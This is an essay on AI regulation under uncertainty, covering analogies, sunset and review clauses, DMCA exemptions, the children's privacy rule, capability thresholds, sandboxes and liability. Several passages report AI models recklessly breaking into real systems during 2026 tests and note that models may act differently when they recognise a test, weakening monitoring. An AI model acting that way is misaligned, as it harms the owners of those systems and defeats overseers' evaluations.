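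The California report draws the principle "trust but verify" from consumer products such as tobacco and from the energy industry. By this it means that governments should use companies' expertise but have independent people check their claims. It recommends publishing safety information, protecting whistleblowers, supporting outside evaluations and setting up a system for reporting harm after release. SB 53, which Newsom signed three months later, included most of these measures but did not require outside evaluations.

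The tobacco precedent fits AI only partly, because disclosure helps most when somebody already knows the answer. Tobacco companies' own research showed that their product was dangerous, so opening their files would probably have settled the matter years earlier. Anthropic opened many of its files to METR, whose researchers came away uncertain.

Tobacco and fossil fuels are also easy to remember because their dangers turned out to be real. In 1974 biologists paused some experiments that combined genes from different species because they feared creating new diseases. The American government issued strict laboratory guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them within a few years, once the danger looked much smaller. Someone who started from that case would conclude that early warnings can overstate a danger, though not necessarily that early rules are a mistake.

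### Fifty-five ways to describe AI

Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar, collected 55 analogies for AI in a 2023 review, *AI Is Like…*. They include a tool, a brain, a weapon, an animal, a pollutant and the new electricity. Maas argues that such comparisons influence what engineers build, what scholars study, which problems reach the political agenda, how policymakers discuss them and how courts rule. He also found several disputes about the internet in which the choice of analogy affected the law.

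The choice of comparison matters because each one suggests a different remedy. People who think of AI as a weapon will want export controls. If it is like an animal, the owner should perhaps pay for whatever it damages. If it is like electricity, the main task is to set technical standards and get it to everyone. Each of these remedies may be reasonable for some uses of AI, but the analogy leads people to a remedy before they have looked at the use.

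The judge in the Prodigy case mistakenly treated the service like a newspaper, whose editors can read everything they print. "Tubes" was a decent image for a network's capacity, but it did not help explain why an email arrived late.

Maas wants people to compare several analogies and ask where each one fails. He does not suggest giving up analogies, which would be impossible because lawyers reason from precedent. For the internet precedent, that means asking which feature of the internet a speaker relies on and whether AI shares it. An argument from the harm of conflicting state laws may apply to AI quite well, but an argument that legislators only need to consult the engineers does not.

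### AI as an ordinary technology

Narayanan and Kapoor think the internet is a good comparison after all. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they put AI in the same class as electricity and the internet, which were hugely important but which people controlled by ordinary means. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. A more capable model changes little by itself. Companies have to turn it into products, and organisations have to change how they work.
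2. This is slow. Factories gained little from electricity for decades, until their owners rearranged production around electric motors.
3. It is slowest where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine, because safety rules and caution hold people back.
4. Society will therefore have time to adapt. Governments should improve its ability to absorb shocks and gather better evidence instead of trying to keep AI in a few hands.

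The figures on adoption are ambiguous. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week by the end of 2025, and that AI spread faster than the personal computer had. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that many people use it only a little. They cite a 2024 survey in which about 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI, but only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours involved its use.

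The argument is weakest inside the AI companies, which don't have to wait for hospitals or factories to reorganise. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks are now emerging earlier, "during AI development itself", and that progress has outpaced several practices for managing them. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect companies to control AI with familiar methods such as monitoring and limits on access, but AISI's December findings suggest that monitoring is becoming less dependable.

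The break-ins of summer 2026 offer evidence for both sides. Anthropic told Congress in a letter that its incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" of its tests. A misconfiguration is an ordinary security failure with ordinary remedies. Anthropic later backed away from the letter and concluded that the models had also behaved recklessly, discounting signs that the systems they were attacking were real.

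Casado's claim that existing rules are enough for now is stronger than anything in *AI as Normal Technology*, which recommends that governments do much more to monitor AI and study its risks. Existing law covers part of the problem. If an AI agent damaged a company's systems, the company could sue the developer for negligence. But the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes people who *intentionally* access a computer without permission, and prosecutors would probably struggle to apply it to a developer whose model broke in during a test that nobody meant to connect to the internet.

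## Which kinds of rules cope best with uncertainty about AI?

Legislators who don't know how dangerous AI is can wait for better evidence, pass a permanent rule, or pass a rule with a built-in schedule or trigger for revising it as evidence arrives. Scholars call the last option adaptive regulation.

It often beats the other two on paper, but in practice it depends on whether anyone collects the evidence and whether the rule changes afterwards. The most successful programmes pay independent experts to investigate and let an agency act on what they find. Expiry dates have a much less consistent record, and they can remove good rules as easily as bad ones.

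### Waiting, acting, and acting for now

Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a new kind of AI system will do serious harm. A rule against it costs society 5 units in an early period and 10 in a later one. Between the two periods, everyone learns whether the danger is real. The expected costs are:

- **Permanent rule:** 5 + 10 = 15, whether or not the danger is real.
- **Revisable rule:** 5 + 0.2 × 10 = 7, because the legislature keeps the rule only if the danger proves real.
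- **Waiting:** 0.2 × (early harm + 10), because if the danger is real, society suffers the early harm and then pays for the later rule.

Waiting is therefore worse than adopting the revisable rule if the early harm exceeds 25, and worse than adopting the permanent rule only if it exceeds 65. Between those values, acting early makes sense only if the rule can be undone.

The figure of 25 is the early cost of the rule divided by the chance of harm, or 5 ÷ 0.2. Someone who puts the chance at 5 percent would wait unless the early harm exceeded 100. But if a simple reporting duty prevented the same harm at an early cost of 1, that person would act if the harm exceeded 20. People who disagree strongly about the danger can therefore still agree on rules that cost little.

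The calculation assumes that the rule prevents all of the early harm, that people learn the truth, and that the legislature then drops an unnecessary rule. If the rule prevents only half of the early harm, the break-even point doubles to 50. The other two assumptions matter in much the same way as each other, since legislators will probably keep a rule if they never learn that it is unnecessary:

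| Chance that an unnecessary rule ends | Expected cost of the rule | Waiting is worse if early harm exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7 | 25 |
| 75% | 9 | 35 |
| 50% | 11 | 45 |
| 0% | 15 | 65 |

Congress was slow to act on privacy even after it knew the danger was real. Assuming that a government will act promptly in that situation also makes waiting look better than it is.

It is hard to tell whether a rule is necessary, because a rule that works prevents the harm that would have shown the need for it. The evidence then has to come from tests, near misses or places without the rule.

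### Do temporary laws end?

A sunset clause ends a law on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. A review clause is weaker, because the law stays in force regardless of what the reviewers find.

Temporary laws end more often than many scholars assume, at least in Israel. Bar-Siman-Tov (2017), in *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation*, reports that most of the temporary laws he studied in the Israeli parliament had expired. Temporary laws grew from 3.5 percent of new legislation in the first parliament to 15.4 percent in the nineteenth. However, his findings cast doubt on the idea that legislators use such laws to test policies and learn from the results.

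Sunset clauses have a less encouraging record elsewhere. The Westminster Foundation for Democracy (2022), which works with parliaments in many countries, says that emergency measures often continue despite sunset clauses. In a study of nine countries and the European Union, the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, found that few routinely put time limits on regulations.

Many statutes authorise spending on a programme only until a certain year, but Congress can keep funding it afterwards, and routinely does. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) report *Expired and Expiring Authorizations of Appropriations* (2026) counted 1,447 authorisations that had expired before 2026, and linked 512 of them to $494 billion of that year's funding. CBO (2024) estimated that almost half of the authorisations on its list that year had expired at least ten years earlier; the oldest dated from 1980. These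 dates are not quite sunset clauses, because the rest of a programme's law usually stays in force, but they show that a deadline achieves little if nothing happens when it passes.

American states have experimented with stricter deadlines since 1976, when Colorado passed a "sunset" law that would close state agencies unless legislators renewed them. The Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, by an economist who studied about sixty years of data, says that several states had repealed or softened such laws by the 1990s. He and a colleague estimate that sunset laws raised a state's output per person by about 27 percent within ten years. Such a large effect is hard to believe for a law about reviewing agencies, and the estimate shrinks considerably when they leave out states that lack a good comparison. Their more modest conclusion, that reviews work only if an agency could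 actually close, is easier to accept.

A law is also more likely to survive its expiry date if somebody powerful wants to keep it. Congress kept extending the Internet Tax Freedom Act, which saved internet companies and their customers money. Rich companies might gain from letting an AI safety rule expire, even if the danger were real. My arithmetic above doesn't account for needed rules expiring, so the table makes expiry dates look safer than they are.

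Congress can also let a popular law expire by accident. Both parties broadly supported a law that protected companies from lawsuits when they shared information about cyberattacks, but it expired on 30 September 2025 during a budget fight. Congress revived it six weeks later.

### Three-year exemptions

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 provides a long record of expiry dates in internet law. It made it illegal to bypass a digital lock on a copyrighted work, such as the copy protection on a DVD. The ban is permanent, but Congress worried that it would also block lawful uses, so it added a procedure that U.S. Copyright Office (2024) describes as a "fail-safe":

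1. Every three years, the office invites petitions for exemptions.
2. Petitioners must show that the ban will probably hamper a particular lawful use during the next three years.
3. Opponents respond, and the head of the office recommends which exemptions to grant.
4. The Librarian of Congress grants them for three years, and then they expire.

This procedure has helped the law adapt to technologies that few people had in mind in 1998. Manufacturers later put copyrighted software into tractors, cars and pacemakers, so the ban could affect people who only wanted to repair a machine. Officials granted 22 exemptions in the 2015 review, some for such devices. In 2024 they added one for repairing food equipment in shops and restaurants.

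The reviews have also removed exemptions that people needed. From 2006 officials allowed customers to unlock their mobile phones to change networks, but the 2012 review dropped the exemption for phones bought after 26 January 2013. Leahy (2014) told the Senate, in *Consumer Choice and Wireless Competition Act*, that more than 110,000 people had signed a petition to restore it. Representative Bob Goodlatte said in the Congressional Record (2014) that "outraged consumers flooded Congress and the White House with complaints". Congress restored the exemption in the summer of 2014, about eighteen months after it had lapsed. That was quick for Congress, but most exemptions have less public support.

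Petitioners for exemptions originally had to prove their case from scratch every three years. At a public meeting, the U.S. Copyright Office (2016) admitted that this had become burdensome, especially for people seeking renewals. In the next review, it introduced a simpler procedure for unopposed renewals (*Section 1201 Rulemaking*, U.S. Copyright Office, 2018). In the current review, it has received 43 renewal petitions and plans to recommend renewing all but one of the existing exemptions (*Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, U.S. Copyright Office, 2026). Supporters of the remaining exemption, which covers repairing medical devices, must make their case again because opponents raised serious objections.

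But somebody still has to file a petition. In 2021 officials granted an exemption that let people with physical disabilities bypass a lock to play video games with their own controllers. The Copyright Office thought the case was strong enough to recommend that Congress make the exemption permanent. Nobody petitioned to renew it in the next review, so it expired in 2024.

That review also rejected a request from AI researchers for legal permission to get around account checks and similar safeguards when testing generative AI systems for biased, sexually explicit or infringing output. The NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that advises on these reviews, supported an exemption. The Copyright Office concluded that copyright law was not the main obstacle, because companies control access to their own platforms and an exemption would not change that. An official told IPWatchdog that the request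 "simply is not within the scope of 1201", the relevant section of the law (*Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking*, 2024).

This was probably the right reading of the law, but it meant the researchers could only turn to Congress. A scheduled review can fix only the problems that the original statute lets officials fix. The next exemptions will not take effect until October 2027, a long wait for anyone studying a model that its developer may replace within months.

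### An agency that can rewrite the details

Also in 1998, Congress took a different approach to children's privacy. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act requires websites and online services to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13. The act left many of the details to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which issued its first rule in November 1999. The rule has no expiry date, so it stays in force until the FTC changes it.

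The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act lists some kinds of "personal information" and lets the FTC add others that allow someone to contact a particular person. This has kept the definition reasonably current. In 2013 the FTC added photographs, recordings and the identifiers that advertisers use to follow people between websites. The FTC's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) added government identification numbers and biometric identifiers, such as fingerprints. Because Congress expected its list to be incomplete and let the FTC extend it, it did not have to predict fingerprint readers on tablets.

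The latest revision took a long time, however:

- **July 2019:** The FTC opened its review, and received more than 175,000 comments.
- **January 2024:** It published its proposed changes.
- **January 2025:** It approved the final version four days before President Trump took office and froze unpublished rules.
- **April 2025:** It published a version with minor changes, after the new chairman had reviewed it, as Keller and Heckman (2025), a law firm, describes.
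- **April 2026:** Companies had to comply with most of the changes.

The FTC was slow, taking nearly seven years, and it still left some problems unaddressed. It postponed changes on school technology because the Education Department was planning rules that might conflict with them. Some people had asked for stronger age checks on sites with a mixed audience, but the FTC said it lacked the evidence to weigh the benefits and burdens of such checks.

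The Federal Trade Commission cannot change the age limit of 13 in its children's privacy rule, because Congress wrote that limit into the statute. It also cannot make operators of general-audience websites responsible for children they don't know about, so a child can often get past the law by typing a false birthday. Still, the rule has adapted better than most internet laws from the 1990s. A similar AI law could state its purpose and limits and let an agency update the tests and definitions.

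### How rarely regulators plan to learn

The children's privacy rule lets the FTC respond to new evidence, but it doesn't ensure that anyone produces that evidence. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, looked for American programmes in which regulators had committed in advance to reconsidering a rule and were making a systematic effort to gather new facts before they did.

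They collected 32 initiatives that supposedly involved revising old rules, mostly in health, safety and the environment. Only five qualified, and these covered air pollution, air safety, the safety of medicines after approval, and nutrition standards for people and for animals.

The researchers excluded more than half of the initiatives because they could not confirm that anyone had carried them out, or because the changes were minor. Six of these were promises to review rules every two, three or five years. Other agencies changed rules without gathering evidence, or gathered it but left their rules unchanged. The road safety regulator, for instance, published a series of studies of its past rules, but its staff knew of no case in which it had used the studies to adjust a rule.

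McCray and colleagues found their cases partly by asking lawyers and officials for suggestions, so five out of 32 is not a reliable estimate of how common planned revision is. It is presumably much rarer among all rules, because the list contained only programmes that people had already described as revising rules.

The air pollution programme is their best example. In 1977 Congress told the EPA to review its limits for common pollutants every five years. Outside scientists check the agency's summary of the evidence before its policy staff decide whether to change a limit. For fine particles, Congress also paid for a ten-year research programme that fed into the planned reviews.

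The EPA at first limited the total weight of particles in the air. When studies showed that small particles were more harmful, it switched to limiting those under 10 micrometres across, and later added limits for those under 2.5. Without the reviews it must complete every five years, it might have kept regulating total weight for much longer. The agency often missed that deadline, though, and began several reviews only after opponents sued and courts ordered it to.

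In the successful programmes, the pressure to revise rules came from outside the agency, and a separate group assessed the evidence. This makes sense because officials who wrote a rule have reasons to defend it. Similarly, the UK's AI Security Institute tests models but does not regulate the companies that make them. The IRGC's *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2018), a report on a conference of risk researchers, discusses extending planned revision to self-driving cars and synthetic biology, which, like AI, change quickly enough to need it.

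### Reports need investigators

Air safety shows how much regulators can learn from incidents. The National Transportation Safety Board sends a team to every civil aviation accident in the United States, studies near misses, and keeps a database to find patterns that a single crash would not reveal. Congress made the board fully independent after cargo doors on some DC-10s failed in flight and the aviation regulator was accused of resisting the board's advice. According to McCray and colleagues, by 2010 the board had issued well over 10,000 recommendations on all forms of transport, and the authorities had adopted more than 80 percent of them.

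Drug safety reporting worked much less well. A doctor had to suspect that a medicine was causing the patient's symptoms, consider that the prescription might have been a mistake, and take the trouble to file a report. The reports also contained little information about how well a drug worked in ordinary use. After the painkiller Vioxx turned out to have serious side effects, a scientific panel recommended in 2006 that regulators review all the evidence on each new drug after five years, and that a new partnership with industry pay for the necessary studies.

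AI incident reporting currently looks more like the old drug system than the aviation one. Reports under California's SB 53 go to the state's emergency services office, but the law does not create a team of technical investigators. An independent investigator with access to the records might have noticed sooner that Anthropic's models had behaved recklessly in the 2026 break-ins, without relying on the company to correct its first account.

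Disclosure alone produces some knowledge, but outsiders often can't use it, as with the evidence METR saw at Anthropic but could not publish. Even clear evidence may change nothing, as with the FTC's survey of website privacy in 2000. Reporting duties are still worth having, because every other kind of revisable rule depends on what they reveal.

### Duties triggered by what a model can do

A capability threshold, unlike a compute threshold, depends on what a model can do. For example, a developer or regulator might decide in advance that a model needs stronger security and safeguards before release if it can give a beginner real help in making a biological weapon. The developer then tests each new model for that ability.

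AI companies have tried this mainly through their own policies. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter protections to a new model, Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's threshold for help with weapons. Under this arrangement, uncertainty was enough to trigger the protections. SB 53 now requires the largest developers to publish how they set and test such thresholds, but they still choose the thresholds themselves and can change them later if they publish their reasons.

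Capability thresholds stay useful for longer than compute thresholds, because a dangerous ability remains dangerous when training becomes cheaper. Moving from compute to capability resembles the EPA's decision to stop measuring all the dust in the air and measure the particles that made people ill. Capabilities are harder to measure than dust, though, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. If it does, or if testers fail to draw out what it can do, the duties tied to the threshold may never apply. A law could reduce this risk by using several triggers, such as computation, test results and the number of users, any one of which would be enough to cover a model.

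### Supervised trials

In a regulatory sandbox, a company tests a product on a limited scale while officials supervise the test and relax some of the usual rules. Britain's financial regulator opened a well-known one in 2016, and many countries copied it. The EU's AI Act requires member states to provide sandboxes for AI, and Utah has offered companies temporary relief from some state rules since 2024. Ted Cruz's bill would offer similar relief from federal rules.

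Firms that took part in the British scheme found it easier to raise money. This is useful for a small company, but it is stronger evidence of investors' confidence than of safety.

Small trials find common faults but often miss rare ones. If 1,000 people use a product and none is harmed, we can be about 95 percent confident only that the true rate of harm is below roughly 3 in 1,000. A product with 100 million users could still harm up to 300,000 of them. McCray and colleagues make the same point about medicines, which are tested on fairly small and healthy groups, and whose real trial some people think begins after approval.

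A sandbox also needs containment, as the break-ins of summer 2026 showed. Congress has passed so few AI laws that companies have little reason to apply for relief from them, which limits what a federal sandbox could achieve for now.

### Paying for the harm afterwards

Liability lets people sue after an injury, so legislators do not need to predict which products will be dangerous. In principle, it can also prevent harm. In the earlier example, a company that expected to pay for all the early harm would face an expected bill of 0.2 × early harm. It would therefore spend 5 on prevention once the harm exceeded 25, which is the same threshold above which the revisable rule is better than waiting.

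The company will do this only if it expects to pay in full. If its assets and insurance together are worth 20, its expected bill cannot exceed 0.2 × 20 = 4, so it will not spend 5 on prevention even if the harm could reach 1,000. It will also spend too little if victims can't prove what caused their injury, or if it underestimates the risk. Liability therefore works best for moderate, traceable injuries and worst for disasters.

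A new European directive deals with part of the problem of proof. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and lets judges presume a product was defective if technical complexity makes the defect excessively difficult for the victim to prove. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law.

Courts can also create bad incentives, as the Prodigy ruling did, and neither judges nor Congress has to check for such mistakes on a set schedule.

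### Objections to revisable rules

Frequent reviews may favour industry, because a large company can send lawyers to every one and a charity or volunteer group may not be able to. McCray and colleagues suggest this is one reason public-interest groups have not campaigned for planned revision. The copyright reviews also point to an advantage for industry. Film and music companies opposed new exemptions in 2024 with well-prepared submissions, while the exemption for disabled players ended because nobody defended it. A partial remedy is to make protections continue unless someone shows a reason to end them, as the children's privacy rule does. However, this makes unnecessary rules harder to remove, a drawback it shares with permanent rules.

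Companies object that they cannot plan around rules that keep changing. This is a fair complaint about net neutrality, where the rules changed with the party in the White House. A scheduled review of a few named items is much less disruptive, especially if it gives companies time to comply. McCray and colleagues speculate that firms may even prefer a poor rule that stays the same to a better one that upsets their business plans. Stability is probably worth less to AI developers, who replace their models every few months, than to a company building a power station.

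The courts are a bigger obstacle in the United States. *Loper Bright* ended judges' deference to agencies' readings of unclear statutes, so an agency can no longer be very confident that courts will let it stretch an old law to cover a new technology. But Congress can still give an agency explicit power to update a definition, as it did with children's personal information. In 2025 the Supreme Court rejected, six to three, a claim that Congress had given the FCC too much freedom over a telephone subsidy. An adaptive AI law is therefore possible, but Congress would have to spell out what the agency may change and within what limits. Members who can't agree on the substance may find this no easier than writing the rule themselves.

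Re-examining rules also takes money. Officials told McCray and colleagues that they could barely afford to write new rules, let alone revisit old ones. Scientists reviewed American nutrition standards about every five years for decades, but only occasionally once the programme lost its core funding in 1995.

Finally, some harms may arrive before any scheduled revision can address them. The copyright review takes about sixteen months and the children's privacy revision took nearly seven years, while open-weight models can match leading closed ones on hacking tasks within months. An agency can act faster if it already has emergency powers. In March 2019 the American aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX three days after the plane's second fatal crash, although many other countries had already grounded it.

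Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once people have copied it. In the earlier example, a government that waited could still prevent the later harm by paying 10 for a rule. If that option disappears and the later harm would be 100, waiting has an expected cost of at least 0.2 × 100 = 20, even with no early harm. That is more than the 15 that a permanent rule would cost, provided the rule works. The argument supports strict testing before release for the few models that might be this dangerous, rather than a general ban.
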